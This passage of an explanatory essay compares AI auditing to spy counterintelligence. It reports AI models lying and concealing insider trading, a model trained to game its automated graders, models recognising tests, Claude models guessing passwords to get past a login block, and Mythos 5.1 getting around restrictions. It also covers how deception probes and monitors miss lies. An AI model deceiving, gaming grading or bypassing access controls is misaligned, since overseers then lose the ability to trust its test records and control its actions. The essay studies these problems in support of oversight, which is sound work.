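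Other probes are designed to detect lies. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3, an open model made by Meta, then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. The probes' accuracy index ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. When the threshold was set to falsely flag 1% of ordinary conversations, they detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

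These figures are far better than the polygraph's, but false alarms would be a problem if lies were rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. A million answers would then include 1,000 lies, and the probe would catch at least 950 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so about one alarm in 11 or 12 would be correct. Checking about 11,000 flagged answers is still much easier than checking a million.

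The probes also worked less well on other kinds of lies. On a later set of more than 70,000 examples from four open models, existing lie detectors, including probes, consistently missed some types of lie, especially when the conversation gave no sign that the model was lying. One likely reason is that a probe learns whatever distinguishes its training examples. If most of the lies in those examples were ones a researcher told the model to tell, the probe may recognise obedience to such instructions better than dishonesty.

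UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the reasoning models write out is becoming a weaker check on them. This makes methods that examine a model's internals more important.

### Audits of a model with a planted aim

After Aspillaga defected, the CIA learned that it had missed dozens of Cuban double agents. Until then, it had no way to measure how many its checks had missed. AI researchers can measure what their checks miss by giving a model a hidden aim and asking other people to find it.

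In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with the automated systems used to grade it in training, even if users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this aim. Three teams discovered it, with methods including searching the training data, questioning the model and examining its internal activity. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data or the model's internal workings, did not find the aim.

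The experiment tested the examiners on a question whose answer the experimenters already knew. Its results can help an evaluator decide how much to trust a clean audit of another model. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and assumes the audit never reports an aim that isn't there. If the audit detects three out of four hidden aims, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2.7%.

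A weaker audit provides much less reassurance. Later in 2025, Anthropic built an AI investigator that found the same model's aim in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another program combined the results of many investigations. At the 13% rate, a single attempt that found nothing would lower the 10% chance only to about 8.8%. Today's models may be better investigators, but the models they examine have also become more capable.

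The three-in-four figure comes from only four teams and one planted aim, so it is very rough. An aim trained into a model on purpose may also leave clearer traces than one that develops by accident. Testing the examiners on a set of planted aims they have never seen, added by several methods, would give a better estimate. Even then, the evaluator would have to assume that unplanned aims are about as hard to find as planted ones.

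### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers can examine a model in more ways than outsiders can, because they have its training data, its earlier versions and records of how their own staff use it. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need similar access. It says that testing a finished model is not enough, partly because the model may recognize that it is being tested and partly because it can do harm inside the company before its release.

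OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced pilots with four organisations. Two of the pilots bear directly on whether test records are reliable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether this happens in tests and in the company's own use of the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

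Neither organisation had reported findings by early December. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, had already published an assessment based on much fuller access to Anthropic's internal information, but that assessment was about how much AI was speeding up research.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. But Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which will help readers judge how far to trust a favourable report.

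### Whether a model has a hidden loyalty

A double agent already works for somebody else, but most models may have no hidden allegiance. A model with no plan for how to act outside tests can still behave differently in them, because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

Much of the misconduct that developers find also doesn't resemble a spy's. When a login screen blocked a task, every Claude model that Anthropic tested tried in every run to guess the password or get access some other way. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had rewarded this. A model hiding a long-term plan would have good reason to avoid such conspicuous behaviour. Mythos 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, apparently to finish the user's task rather than to pursue an aim of its own.

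Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment, meaning aims their developers did not intend, that affects their behaviour generally. The company bases this conclusion partly on test results, and also on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of how it trained the current models. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, may be more common than it believes.

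Even so, a test record cannot rule out a hidden aim. Suppose a developer thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a model has an aim that would make it behave well in every test. After a million good results, the chance is still one in 1,000, because a model with that aim would have produced the same results. The developer needs other evidence to justify the low figure, such as knowledge of how the model was trained. Developers also correct or discard models that fail their tests, so released models tend to have good records whether training has fixed the fault or taught them to recognise the test.

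Models are harder to test than double agents in one respect. A report that harms the other side can help clear a suspected double agent, but a model usually gives up nothing by answering a test correctly. An evaluator can offer a model an opportunity that would attract it if it had a hidden aim, but a refusal is informative only if the model might have believed the opportunity was real.

Monitoring real use does not require a convincing simulation. It can show whether a model behaves as well in ordinary work as it did in tests, if the monitors catch misbehavior. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-running deception. This is some evidence against a hidden aim, but it would be stronger if Anthropic had also measured how often the same monitors detect a hidden aim that researchers have planted.
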